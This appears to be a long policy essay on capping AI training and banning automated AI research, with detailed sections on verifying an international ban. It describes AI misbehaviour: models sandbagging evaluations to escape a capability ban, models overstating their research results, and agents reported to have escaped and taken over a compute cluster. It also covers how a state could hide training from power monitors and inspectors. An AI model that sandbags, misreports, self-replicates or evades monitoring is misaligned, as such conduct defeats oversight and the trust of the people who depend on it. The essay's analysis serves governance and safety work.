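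Developers can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, or have it make many attempts and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers straight away, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. These numbers are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, longer reasoning could weaken a limit by an amount that would otherwise take more than four years of progress at the eight-month rate.

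MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, so its limits do not cover the extra computation those models use to reason. Barnett, one of the drafters, suggests in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a dangerous amount of reasoning might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. That may be true for the hardest problems, but Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which does not require a large cluster.

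A common way to teach a model to reason is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. Epoch AI's newsletter includes an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute. MIRI's definition of training includes reinforcement learning, so its 10²³ limit on post-training covers reinforcement learning too.

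That limit still leaves a good deal of room to refine models. Refining a model typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One percent of gpt-oss-120B's training compute would be 5 × 10²² operations, half of what the draft permits. Inspectors would have to approve the work, but the compute limit would not forbid it. Reinforcement learning can take much more than 1 percent, and a rule would need to specify whether the model's failed attempts count toward the total.

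Companies can also spread one training run over several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were trained this way. Those companies have huge data centres, but better methods might let small clusters work together too. A hundred unregistered clusters of 16 chips could then reach 10²⁴ operations in 18 days, though in practice slow connections would make the run take longer. The run would be just as illegal as one in a single building. Splitting it up makes the limit harder to enforce, whereas distillation and longer reasoning let a developer get more capability while obeying the limit.

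### The thresholds already in law

Several governments already use compute thresholds to trigger duties, but none of these thresholds forbids a training run. The first well-known one came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

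The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. Above that level, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", according to the text on ai-act-law.eu, and its developer takes on extra duties to assess and reduce risks. The duties began in August 2025, and Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that companies had a year to comply. The Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, which the Commission can do without a new law.

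The Commission has been slow to use that power. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on an update (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Nine months later it still had not committed to one, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Other parts of the Act have changed since. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes delays to the rules on high-risk systems, some until August 2028. The figure of 10²⁵ appears unchanged.

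France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Raising it makes sense for a rule meant to pick out the most advanced models, because a growing number of ordinary models pass 10²⁵ as computing gets cheaper. A limit meant to prevent dangerous models would have to fall over time, because better methods let more of them stay below a fixed line. Companies will complain loudly when harmless models exceed the limit, but they have little reason to mention dangerous ones that don't.

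The American state laws set their training compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's law also starts in 2027. New York opened a registration website for large developers in November. Its law requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register and publish a safety framework, and all developers above the compute threshold to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million, or $3 million for later violations.

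None of these laws limits how large a model a company can train, and none has made a company give up a valuable training run. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a real cap would survive. The European experience suggests, though, that the power to update a threshold is not enough to keep it current.

### Lowering the limit

The simplest response to algorithmic progress is to lower the limit as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, officials would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ to about 3.5 × 10²³ after one year and 4.4 × 10²² after three. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, they would have to lower the limit to 10²¹ after three years.

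Officials would first have to find out how fast methods were improving. MIRI's draft would give them some evidence, because developers would submit their code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and the agreement's technical body could test the resulting models. The head of that body could lower the limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore restore the looser limit by doing nothing, the same weakness that ended the Antarctic krill rule. Drafters could avoid this by making the limit fall automatically each year unless both countries agreed to stop it. If the automatic rate turned out to be wrong, the two countries could correct it.

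Even a well-run schedule would eventually lower the limit so far that people could break it with hardware the draft doesn't require them to register. Once the limit fell to 10²², anyone with 16 H100s could break it in 18 days. The limit would reach that level in about four and a half years at the eight-month rate, or two years at the tenfold rate. Governments would then have to register smaller clusters, which are easier to hide.

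Scher and colleagues calculate that the size of cluster worth monitoring falls at the same rate as the compute needed for a given ability. If both fall by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 16 H100s would drop to about five after one year and a fifth of one chip after four. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so by then the rule would have to cover home computers too. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could monitor those, but are certain that they should not.

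### Restricting research as well

The MIRI drafters would therefore restrict research on algorithms too. They worry less about steady improvement, which would give officials time to see that the limit was failing, than about a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Another such advance could arrive with little warning.

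Barnett argues that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Engineers will still know the published methods that need less compute, so a limit introduced later has to be set lower from the start.

A limit on training would itself slow some of this research. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Researchers who cannot do large runs will therefore find it harder to tell which ideas matter. Scher and colleagues also think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, few enough for officials to interview them about their work. Such interviews would still be a great intrusion on people who have done nothing wrong, and a government running its own secret project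 would be unlikely to let foreigners interview its staff.

Restrictions on researchers will also do much less once AI systems can do the research. Barnett warns that such systems could improve algorithms quickly just by running, without new training. A limit on training compute would not apply to that work.

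## Can automated AI research and dangerous skills be defined and banned?

Some legislators want to ban automated AI research directly. In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a bill to ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own objectives or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), which relies on a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. Reports of a five-year moratorium on AI that builds AI seem to come from a Forbes column by Lance Eliot, which PulseAugur's *Lawmakers eye regulation for AI-building-AI systems* summarises, and there is no sign of a published bill behind them.

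A ban on automated AI research has to distinguish the forbidden research from what AI companies do every day. A ban on dangerous skills has a similar problem, because models tend to acquire those skills along with useful ones.

### How much research AI already does

IFP, a Washington think tank, divides AI research into software engineering, which includes building and running experiments, and research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth trying.

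AI already does much of the engineering. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's new code, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models produce most of the code at major AI companies. According to Scientific American, Anthropic also said that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was "not inevitable", but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

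METR tracks this kind of work by its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. Researchers time skilled people on various tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success changes with how long the task takes those people, as foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models had reached up to 27 hours. It needed new, harder tasks to measure this, because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*.

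METR estimates that AI models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which means they grow roughly tenfold a year. If that continued until late 2027, the best models would complete half of the tasks that take a person 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. With that failure rate, somebody would still have to check the work.

The evidence on research taste is mixed. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time (five to seven days) improved it by 23 percent. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15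 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew about the method, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

AI may be better suited to working on an open safety problem with a clear score than to inventing a training method. That would fit Epoch AI's results. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up after the first reasoning models in 2024, at least on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Epoch AI warned that work that is harder to check might not have sped up as much.

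It is also unclear how much automation has accelerated AI progress as a whole. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, but IFP reports that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. METR's finding is later and covers a single company, so the two don't necessarily conflict. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, while METR's simple forecast is that AI will do more than 99 percent of research tasks by 2032.

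### What a ban could still prevent

Banning all AI assistance would require companies to write most of their code by hand again. A more realistic ban would cover what Amodei calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

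Although people working with AI assistants might still build superintelligence, a ban on full automation would mainly prevent a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In IFP's most worrying scenario, a jump in hacking ability like the one that came with Anthropic's Mythos model happens every week or even every day. Neither the companies' safety staff nor anyone defending a network could keep up.

One of the main disagreements is whether full automation would cause such an acceleration. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* estimates that better software accounted for about half of AI progress over the previous five years, and suggests that full automation might make software progress ten times faster. It also lists bottlenecks that might prevent this: experiments need chips, good ideas get harder to find, and companies have to retrain each new model from scratch. It doesn't treat any of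 these as decisive.

A ban would prevent little and cost companies some wages if those bottlenecks are strong, but it might prevent the fastest and least supervised part of AI development if they are weak. That makes the ban attractive to people who are unsure about the risk, provided somebody can define what it covers.

### Where assistance ends and autonomy begins

A law could draw the line by requiring human approval before each material stage of the work, as ControlAI's draft does, but it would be hard to keep that approval meaningful. Suppose 1,000 agents each finish a task overnight that would take an engineer a day, and ten employees review the results. At 15 minutes a task, the reviewers would need 250 hours, or 25 hours each, to check one night's work. They would soon fall behind or start approving work they hadn't read. A regulator could limit how many tasks each reviewer handles,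 which inspectors could count, but companies would then argue about what counts as one task.

Amodei prefers a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes a speed limit among five principles for legislation but still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

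A rule that only delays the newest model's part in the research would be easier to apply than a limit on autonomy, because officials would count days instead of judging how much of the research AI does. They would still have to decide which models were significantly more capable, and a company could release a series of small improvements that each fell short of the standard. Staff could also use the new model for safety research and then apply what they learned to making models more capable.

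Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. The gap is a fair measure of how much competition weakens voluntary limits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI escaped human control after six more generations of models, the 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days. He thinks companies on a path to catastrophe should stop even if their competitors don't. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei told readers the wait might get longer, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next.

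IFP would set thresholds for particular research activities. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research or to selling existing AI. IFP thinks people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on such thresholds, since sceptics expect nobody to reach them. But IFP does not settle which activities the thresholds should cover.

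Congress may first want to find out how much AI research is automated. In August 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* in the U.S. House. Whitesides argued that Washington was "essentially flying blind" about how quickly companies were automating research (Rep. Whitesides's office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*).

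The bill deals with the agreements under which the Commerce Department tests new models before companies deploy them, and it doesn't prohibit anything. A developer that signed an agreement would have to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI to develop the model, including an estimate of how much of that work no person reviewed. The testers would also have to check whether the model could do AI research on its own. The bill would require nothing of a developer that didn't sign. Still, a later ban would need figures like the estimate of unreviewed work, and companies would have less reason to distort them before a ban existed.

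### How evaluators measure dangerous skills

To measure hacking, evaluators usually put a model in a practice network with known weaknesses and record how far it gets. To measure persuasion, they ask volunteers for their opinions before and after a conversation with the model. Self-replication is harder to test safely, so evaluators break it into steps such as renting a server, copying the weights and keeping the copy running. The UK's AI Security Institute did this in 2025 with a set of tests called RepliBench. The best model solved more than half of the tasks in 15 of 20 groups when given ten attempts at each task, and models have improved a great deal since.

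A high score on a test shows that a model has the skill being tested, but a model can have the skill and still score low. The evaluators may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. The model may also have detected the test and performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. If a law banned models above a certain score, a model that sandbagged could escape the ban. Evaluators can train a model on similar tasks to bring out its best performance, but the developer has to give them access and has little reason to want a higher score.

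General training makes a ban on dangerous skills harder to draft, because it raises many skills at once. Anthropic said it had not specifically trained Mythos to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A model that can find the bugs that crash a program can often find the bugs that let an intruder in, so a strict limit on hacking skill would also limit programming skill. Developers may have more success with biology, where they can remove specialised texts from the training data without making the model a worse programmer.

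Some proposed definitions would be even harder to test. An amendment that Representative Brad Sherman offered in June 2026 would have covered AI that may show signs of self-awareness, such as keeping and using "an internal model of itself" (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)). An ordinary chatbot that keeps a record of its own abilities and past mistakes might qualify.

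### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies have set their own capability thresholds for automated research, and these differ widely. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined its critical level as achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The company promised to halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy based its threshold on whether a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely.

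METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast. That would be close to Google's example but well short of OpenAI's critical level, though METR used a different starting period. The companies also disagree on which skills to watch. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of risks its framework tracks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation.

No company is publicly known to have abandoned a project because a model crossed one of these thresholds. Senator Sanders's office lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt development in dangerous circumstances and alleges that none of them has acted on its promise. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge not to train a model without adequate safeguards, arguing that it would not help to stop while its competitors continued.

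Companies have slowed down for other reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic briefly paused training after the summer's hacking incidents. Anthropic later moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay (The Straits Times). These decisions show that a company can stop for weeks and survive, but they were left to managers' discretion, and the thresholds apparently played no part. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*).

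### Hacking, copying, persuading and earning

Hacking, self-copying, manipulating people and earning money matter mainly because an AI system could use these skills to escape control or gain power. Building superintelligence doesn't require a model that has them, so banning them would do more to prevent some kinds of disaster than to prevent superintelligence itself.

Hacking is the most useful of the four to legitimate users, and models on sale already do it well, so a ban on the skill would come late. Governments can more easily prohibit the act than the skill. Breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime in most countries, though prosecutors may struggle to apply the law when no person intended the break-in.

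The distinction between skill and act is even more useful for self-replication. Any agent that can manage servers can copy a file, and cloud companies routinely use software that starts extra copies of a program when demand rises. A ban on the ability would cover all of this, while a ban on letting a model copy itself without permission would stop very little legitimate work. The narrower ban would apply only once the dangerous model existed, but a large model would still need hardware to run on. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need the memory of at least 13 H100 GPUs. An escaped copy would have to rent or steal them, and the owner might notice.

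Manipulation is probably the hardest skill to define. Teachers, salespeople and therapists all try to change what people think or do, and many of them now use AI. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that additional training could make a model up to 51 percent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A regulator could use experiments like these to identify companies that deliberately train models to persuade. But changing someone's view of a tax policy is very different from getting them to commit a serious crime, and researchers can't ethically test whether a model could do that.

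A model can acquire resources by earning money, stealing it or taking over computers. IFP reports that the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 also took over one of the company's computing clusters. Senator Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, so even a developer may not notice when its own systems take resources. Banks and cloud providers keep customer records, which make this skill easier to police than manipulation, but officials would still have to distinguish an escaped model from one lawfully running an online shop.

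### More efficient algorithms

Research into efficient algorithms matters most when a government has already limited compute, because a developer restricted to 10²⁴ operations would need better methods to make much further progress. A developer with unlimited chips can manage without them.

Such research leaves almost no physical trace, and nearly everyone in the field does some of it. A method that halves the cost of training a model to read X-rays may do the same for a general-purpose model. Scher and colleagues would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars and have inspectors check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. These inspections would make a forbidden discovery harder to use, but they would not help officials decide which projects to forbid. One of the drafters conceded in an online discussion that the team had no good answer to that problem yet.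 As with gain-of-function research, officials would have to judge a project before knowing its result.

The table applies the four questions from the beginning to each precursor.

| Precursor | Does superintelligence require it? | Can outsiders observe it? | What legitimate work would a ban stop? | How much time would it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | No, but it may be the fastest route | Poorly without access to the company | Little so far | Perhaps months |
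| Self-replication | No | Sometimes, from copies on outside servers | Little, if the ban covers only unauthorised copying | Very little |
| Cyberattack skill | No | Yes, with access to the model | Security testing and much programming | Very little, since models already have it |
| Manipulation | No | Only roughly, through experiments | Some advertising, teaching and counselling | Unclear |
| Acquiring resources | No | Partly, through financial and cloud records | Business done by AI agents | Little |
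| Research into efficient algorithms | Only if compute is scarce | Poorly | Most work on making AI cheaper | Possibly years, unless there is a breakthrough |

Fully automated research is the strongest candidate for a ban, mostly because companies don't yet depend on it. Banning unauthorised self-replication would also require little sacrifice, but the ban would apply only once something had gone badly wrong.

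### Free speech

In the United States, a law restricting AI research would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers what would happen if the government classified AI research, making it a crime to publish certain findings. Its model is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even if private researchers discover it.

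They concluded that courts would treat such a scheme as a "classic prior restraint", a restriction that stops speech before it happens. Judges presume that these restraints are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That standard dates from 1971, when the Supreme Court allowed newspapers to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A paper on cheaper training would rarely meet it, because any disaster would depend on what many other people later did with the method.

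Even the nuclear precedent is shaky. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the restriction was constitutional.

Secrecy can make a difference, though. In 1940 American physicists, at Leo Szilard's urging, withheld measurements showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had got the same measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But the American physicists kept quiet voluntarily, and Mark and Scher point out that much of the basic science behind the bomb was already public. Much of the basic science behind AI is public too, including how a transformer works.

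In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a federal court agreed that the code was speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question is still open. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights.

The government would have a stronger legal position if it regulated what companies do with their computers and left publication alone. A limit on training runs or on unsupervised agents does not stop anyone from writing a paper. Mark and Scher also think that the First Amendment protects text that people use AI to produce, but gives an AI system no speech rights of its own. If they are right, fully automated research may be easier to restrict than research by people, though the First Amendment could still protect people who want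 to publish the results.

Congress could also require companies to get approval before training or releasing a model. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept this even if judges decide that models involve protected speech, because companies would have procedural safeguards against unfair refusals. They worry more about whether an agency could write rules quickly enough. Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts want agencies to have clear authority from legislators for decisions this important.

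Classifying research would restrict university researchers, whose work has the strongest constitutional protection, more than the leading American companies, which already keep most of their best methods secret. It would not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which has described its training methods in detail, so American engineers could still read foreign papers about methods they were forbidden to publish themselves.

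## Could other countries check that an AI ban is kept?

An agreement that bound both Chinese and American developers would need checks, because neither government would trust the other to keep it. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Engineers have since tried some of the verification tools on real hardware, though mostly on one chip or a few racks at a time.

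Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into tracking new chips, finding existing chips, and making sure that monitored chips do only permitted work. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first, because it will have to find ever smaller clusters as algorithms improve.

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, inspectors could watch SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only three producers of the fast memory that AI chips need. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Manufacturers already keep production and sales records, but international tracking is only a proposal, and it would have to cover China's growing chip industry.

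Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which estimates that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traces 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might still be unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

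MIRI's draft treaty would require each country to register every cluster above 16 H100s, with its location and the chips' serial numbers, and to update the register every 90 days. Countries would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The treaty text allows 120 days to register and consolidate these clusters, but the estimate in an appendix for the smallest ones is up to two years. No such register exists yet, but inspectors could check one by comparing it with sales records and visiting a sample of sites.

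Chips could also report their own location through their firmware, the basic software that controls them. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing chips would need an update to do this, and that owners could decline to install it. They thought location reporting would help against smugglers and private buyers but not against a determined government.

Satellite searches already work for large sites. Epoch AI's researchers look for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, according to the group's *Methodology*. By August 2026, its *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the group's warning that it may never hear about some sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of computing power.

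Koopmanschap and Barten also describe an automatic classifier for satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that drew less. Cooling probably explains the difference. A one-megawatt data centre's cooling looks much like a hospital's, but at about 10 megawatts a data centre needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a small building. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

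### Telling training from serving users

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six methods, each meant to give useful evidence even if the others fail. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The other three are technical. Chips could keep a record of their own work, devices called network taps could copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs such as power use.

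The most precise record would come from the chip itself, which would sign a certificate showing which code and data it had used to produce a model. Engineers have built a limited version, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for rival governments to rely on. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security feature in Intel's chips that had passed a demanding certification. China would also have to trust chips that an American company had designed. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

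Power sensors avoid that problem because engineers can add them to existing machines. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing to a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip, 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models or did one of 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their software was 97 percent accurate at telling whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing other work, even for models it had not encountered before. The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the model's weights, which doesn't happen when a finished model answers questions.

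They then tried four ways of disguising training as serving. After they strengthened the detector, it caught at least 99 percent of the disguised training for three of the four, although it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. That is a good result for a prototype, but an operator with more time and money might find a better disguise.

Even with 97 percent accuracy, inspectors could get many wrong readings in a large data centre. One reading from each of 10,000 chips would leave them about 300 errors to investigate. Repeated readings would help if the errors were random, but not if some permitted job always looked like training.

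Two other papers test related ideas. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulates the power use of a whole data centre. Training repeats the same steps, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, which the detector tries to follow as it drifts. The paper also considers what it would cost an operator to hide the rhythm and which other work might imitate it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) again uses measurements from an H200, this time to test whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared. The data include training hidden inside work declared as serving.

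### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared job. A developer would save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would then choose some intervals at random, run the same code on the same data and see whether they got nearly the same weights. If 5 percent of the intervals were false, a random check of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false interval. But a clever developer might invent intermediate results that pass the check, and Baker and colleagues think more research is needed to prevent this.

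Re-running the declared jobs also can't show that there were no others. Inspectors would have to estimate the chips' total work, using power sensors or network taps, and compare it with the declared jobs. Small errors matter because the biggest data centres are so large. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 1 percent of the computing power could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. To keep the error small, inspectors might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of them.

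Some of this equipment has reached the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published after the July staff letter, describes the company's work on a rack of H200s with network taps and a system for re-running jobs. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring devices to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat them and will publish its failures and successes. These projects should reveal more than a laboratory test of one chip, but Amodo reports no published error rate for either company's equipment. Amodo also has a commercial reason to be optimistic, because it builds such devices.

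If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, MIRI's draft would require the owner to switch them off, and inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has no power. Switching them off would protect the ban but take away some of the permitted AI services that the drafters wanted to preserve.

Telling whether a model is being trained or just run is also no longer enough. Scher and colleagues thought the models available in August 2025 could not advance AI research much just by running. Anthropic's models now speed up the company's research, so inspectors would need to know what a running model was working on. That is harder to learn from power use than whether a model is being trained, and reading the model's work directly is more intrusive. The drafters weren't sure how well anyone could monitor this.

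### Checking research

Small experiments are the hardest activity to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's analysis of the new methods behind two models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep the equivalent of 16 without registering them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, so inspectors would mostly have to rely on people.

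Scher lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research. Many already exist in other fields. For example, the US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects thanks to them, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft would offer AI whistleblowers and their families asylum but no reward, because the drafters worried that a reward might look like paying people to betray their country.

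A big project has many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. A secret project could use a smaller and more carefully chosen team, and its members might have no safe way to contact a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that a meeting would not mark anyone as an informer.

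Interviews have a precedent too, since inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may question a plant's staff. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials could interview each other's researchers, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government in the room. Having that person there might prevent abuse, but it would also discourage researchers from talking. Lie detectors wouldn't solve the problem, because scientists haven't shown that the devices work reliably.

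The draft would also have officials track where key researchers work. A sudden move by several of them to an obscure institute could be a warning sign. A centre founded in 1994 helped former Soviet nuclear scientists find peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. AI researchers who lost their jobs to a ban might need similar help.

Auditors could stay full-time at companies that still worked on permitted AI, as government inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also proposes that AI systems review the companies' code and report only possible violations, which would keep trade secrets from human inspectors. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs, but nobody has shown that such a tool could recognise forbidden research when researchers were trying to disguise it.

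Intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI projects and would not need permission to continue. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But a small AI project might leave only messages, payments and rented chips for agents to find.

Most researchers would probably obey a criminal law even if enforcement were patchy. Scher guesses that such a law would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. All of these methods would work less well once AI systems did most of the research, because nobody can interview a copied file or check where it is being used. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. They note that somebody could remove this training, but that person would be another potential whistleblower.

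### A state that hides 10,000 chips

Suppose a government joins MIRI's agreement but keeps 10,000 H100s off the register. The chips alone would draw 7 megawatts, and the complete servers would draw about 10, roughly what 8,000 American homes use.

If each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40 percent of its peak speed, the time needed to reach the cap is:

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days

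Scher and colleagues get 1.2 days with their faster assumptions. The table uses the slower speed for clusters of different sizes.

| H100s | Power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | A very large site with its own electrical infrastructure |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | Unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
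| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | Almost nothing distinctive |

If inspectors first became suspicious when the run started, they would almost certainly be too late to stop it. Under MIRI's draft, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, by which time the run could be over. The Executive Council can order a surprise visit, known as a challenge inspection, but the host then has up to 24 hours to let the inspectors in. To prevent the run, other countries would have to find the site while the government was still collecting chips or preparing the building, work that would probably take months.

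Sales records might reveal the missing chips, especially if tracking had begun before the government decided to cheat. If a million chips were already unaccounted for, another 10,000 would raise the total by only 1 percent.

Satellite images are more promising, but the site would be close to the size at which the classifier started to fail. The classifier was also tested on ordinary data centres, and a government hiding one would try to disguise it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate clusters of about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten more cautiously conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000. Both may be right, since an agency can have a good chance of finding a particular site without being sure it has found them all.

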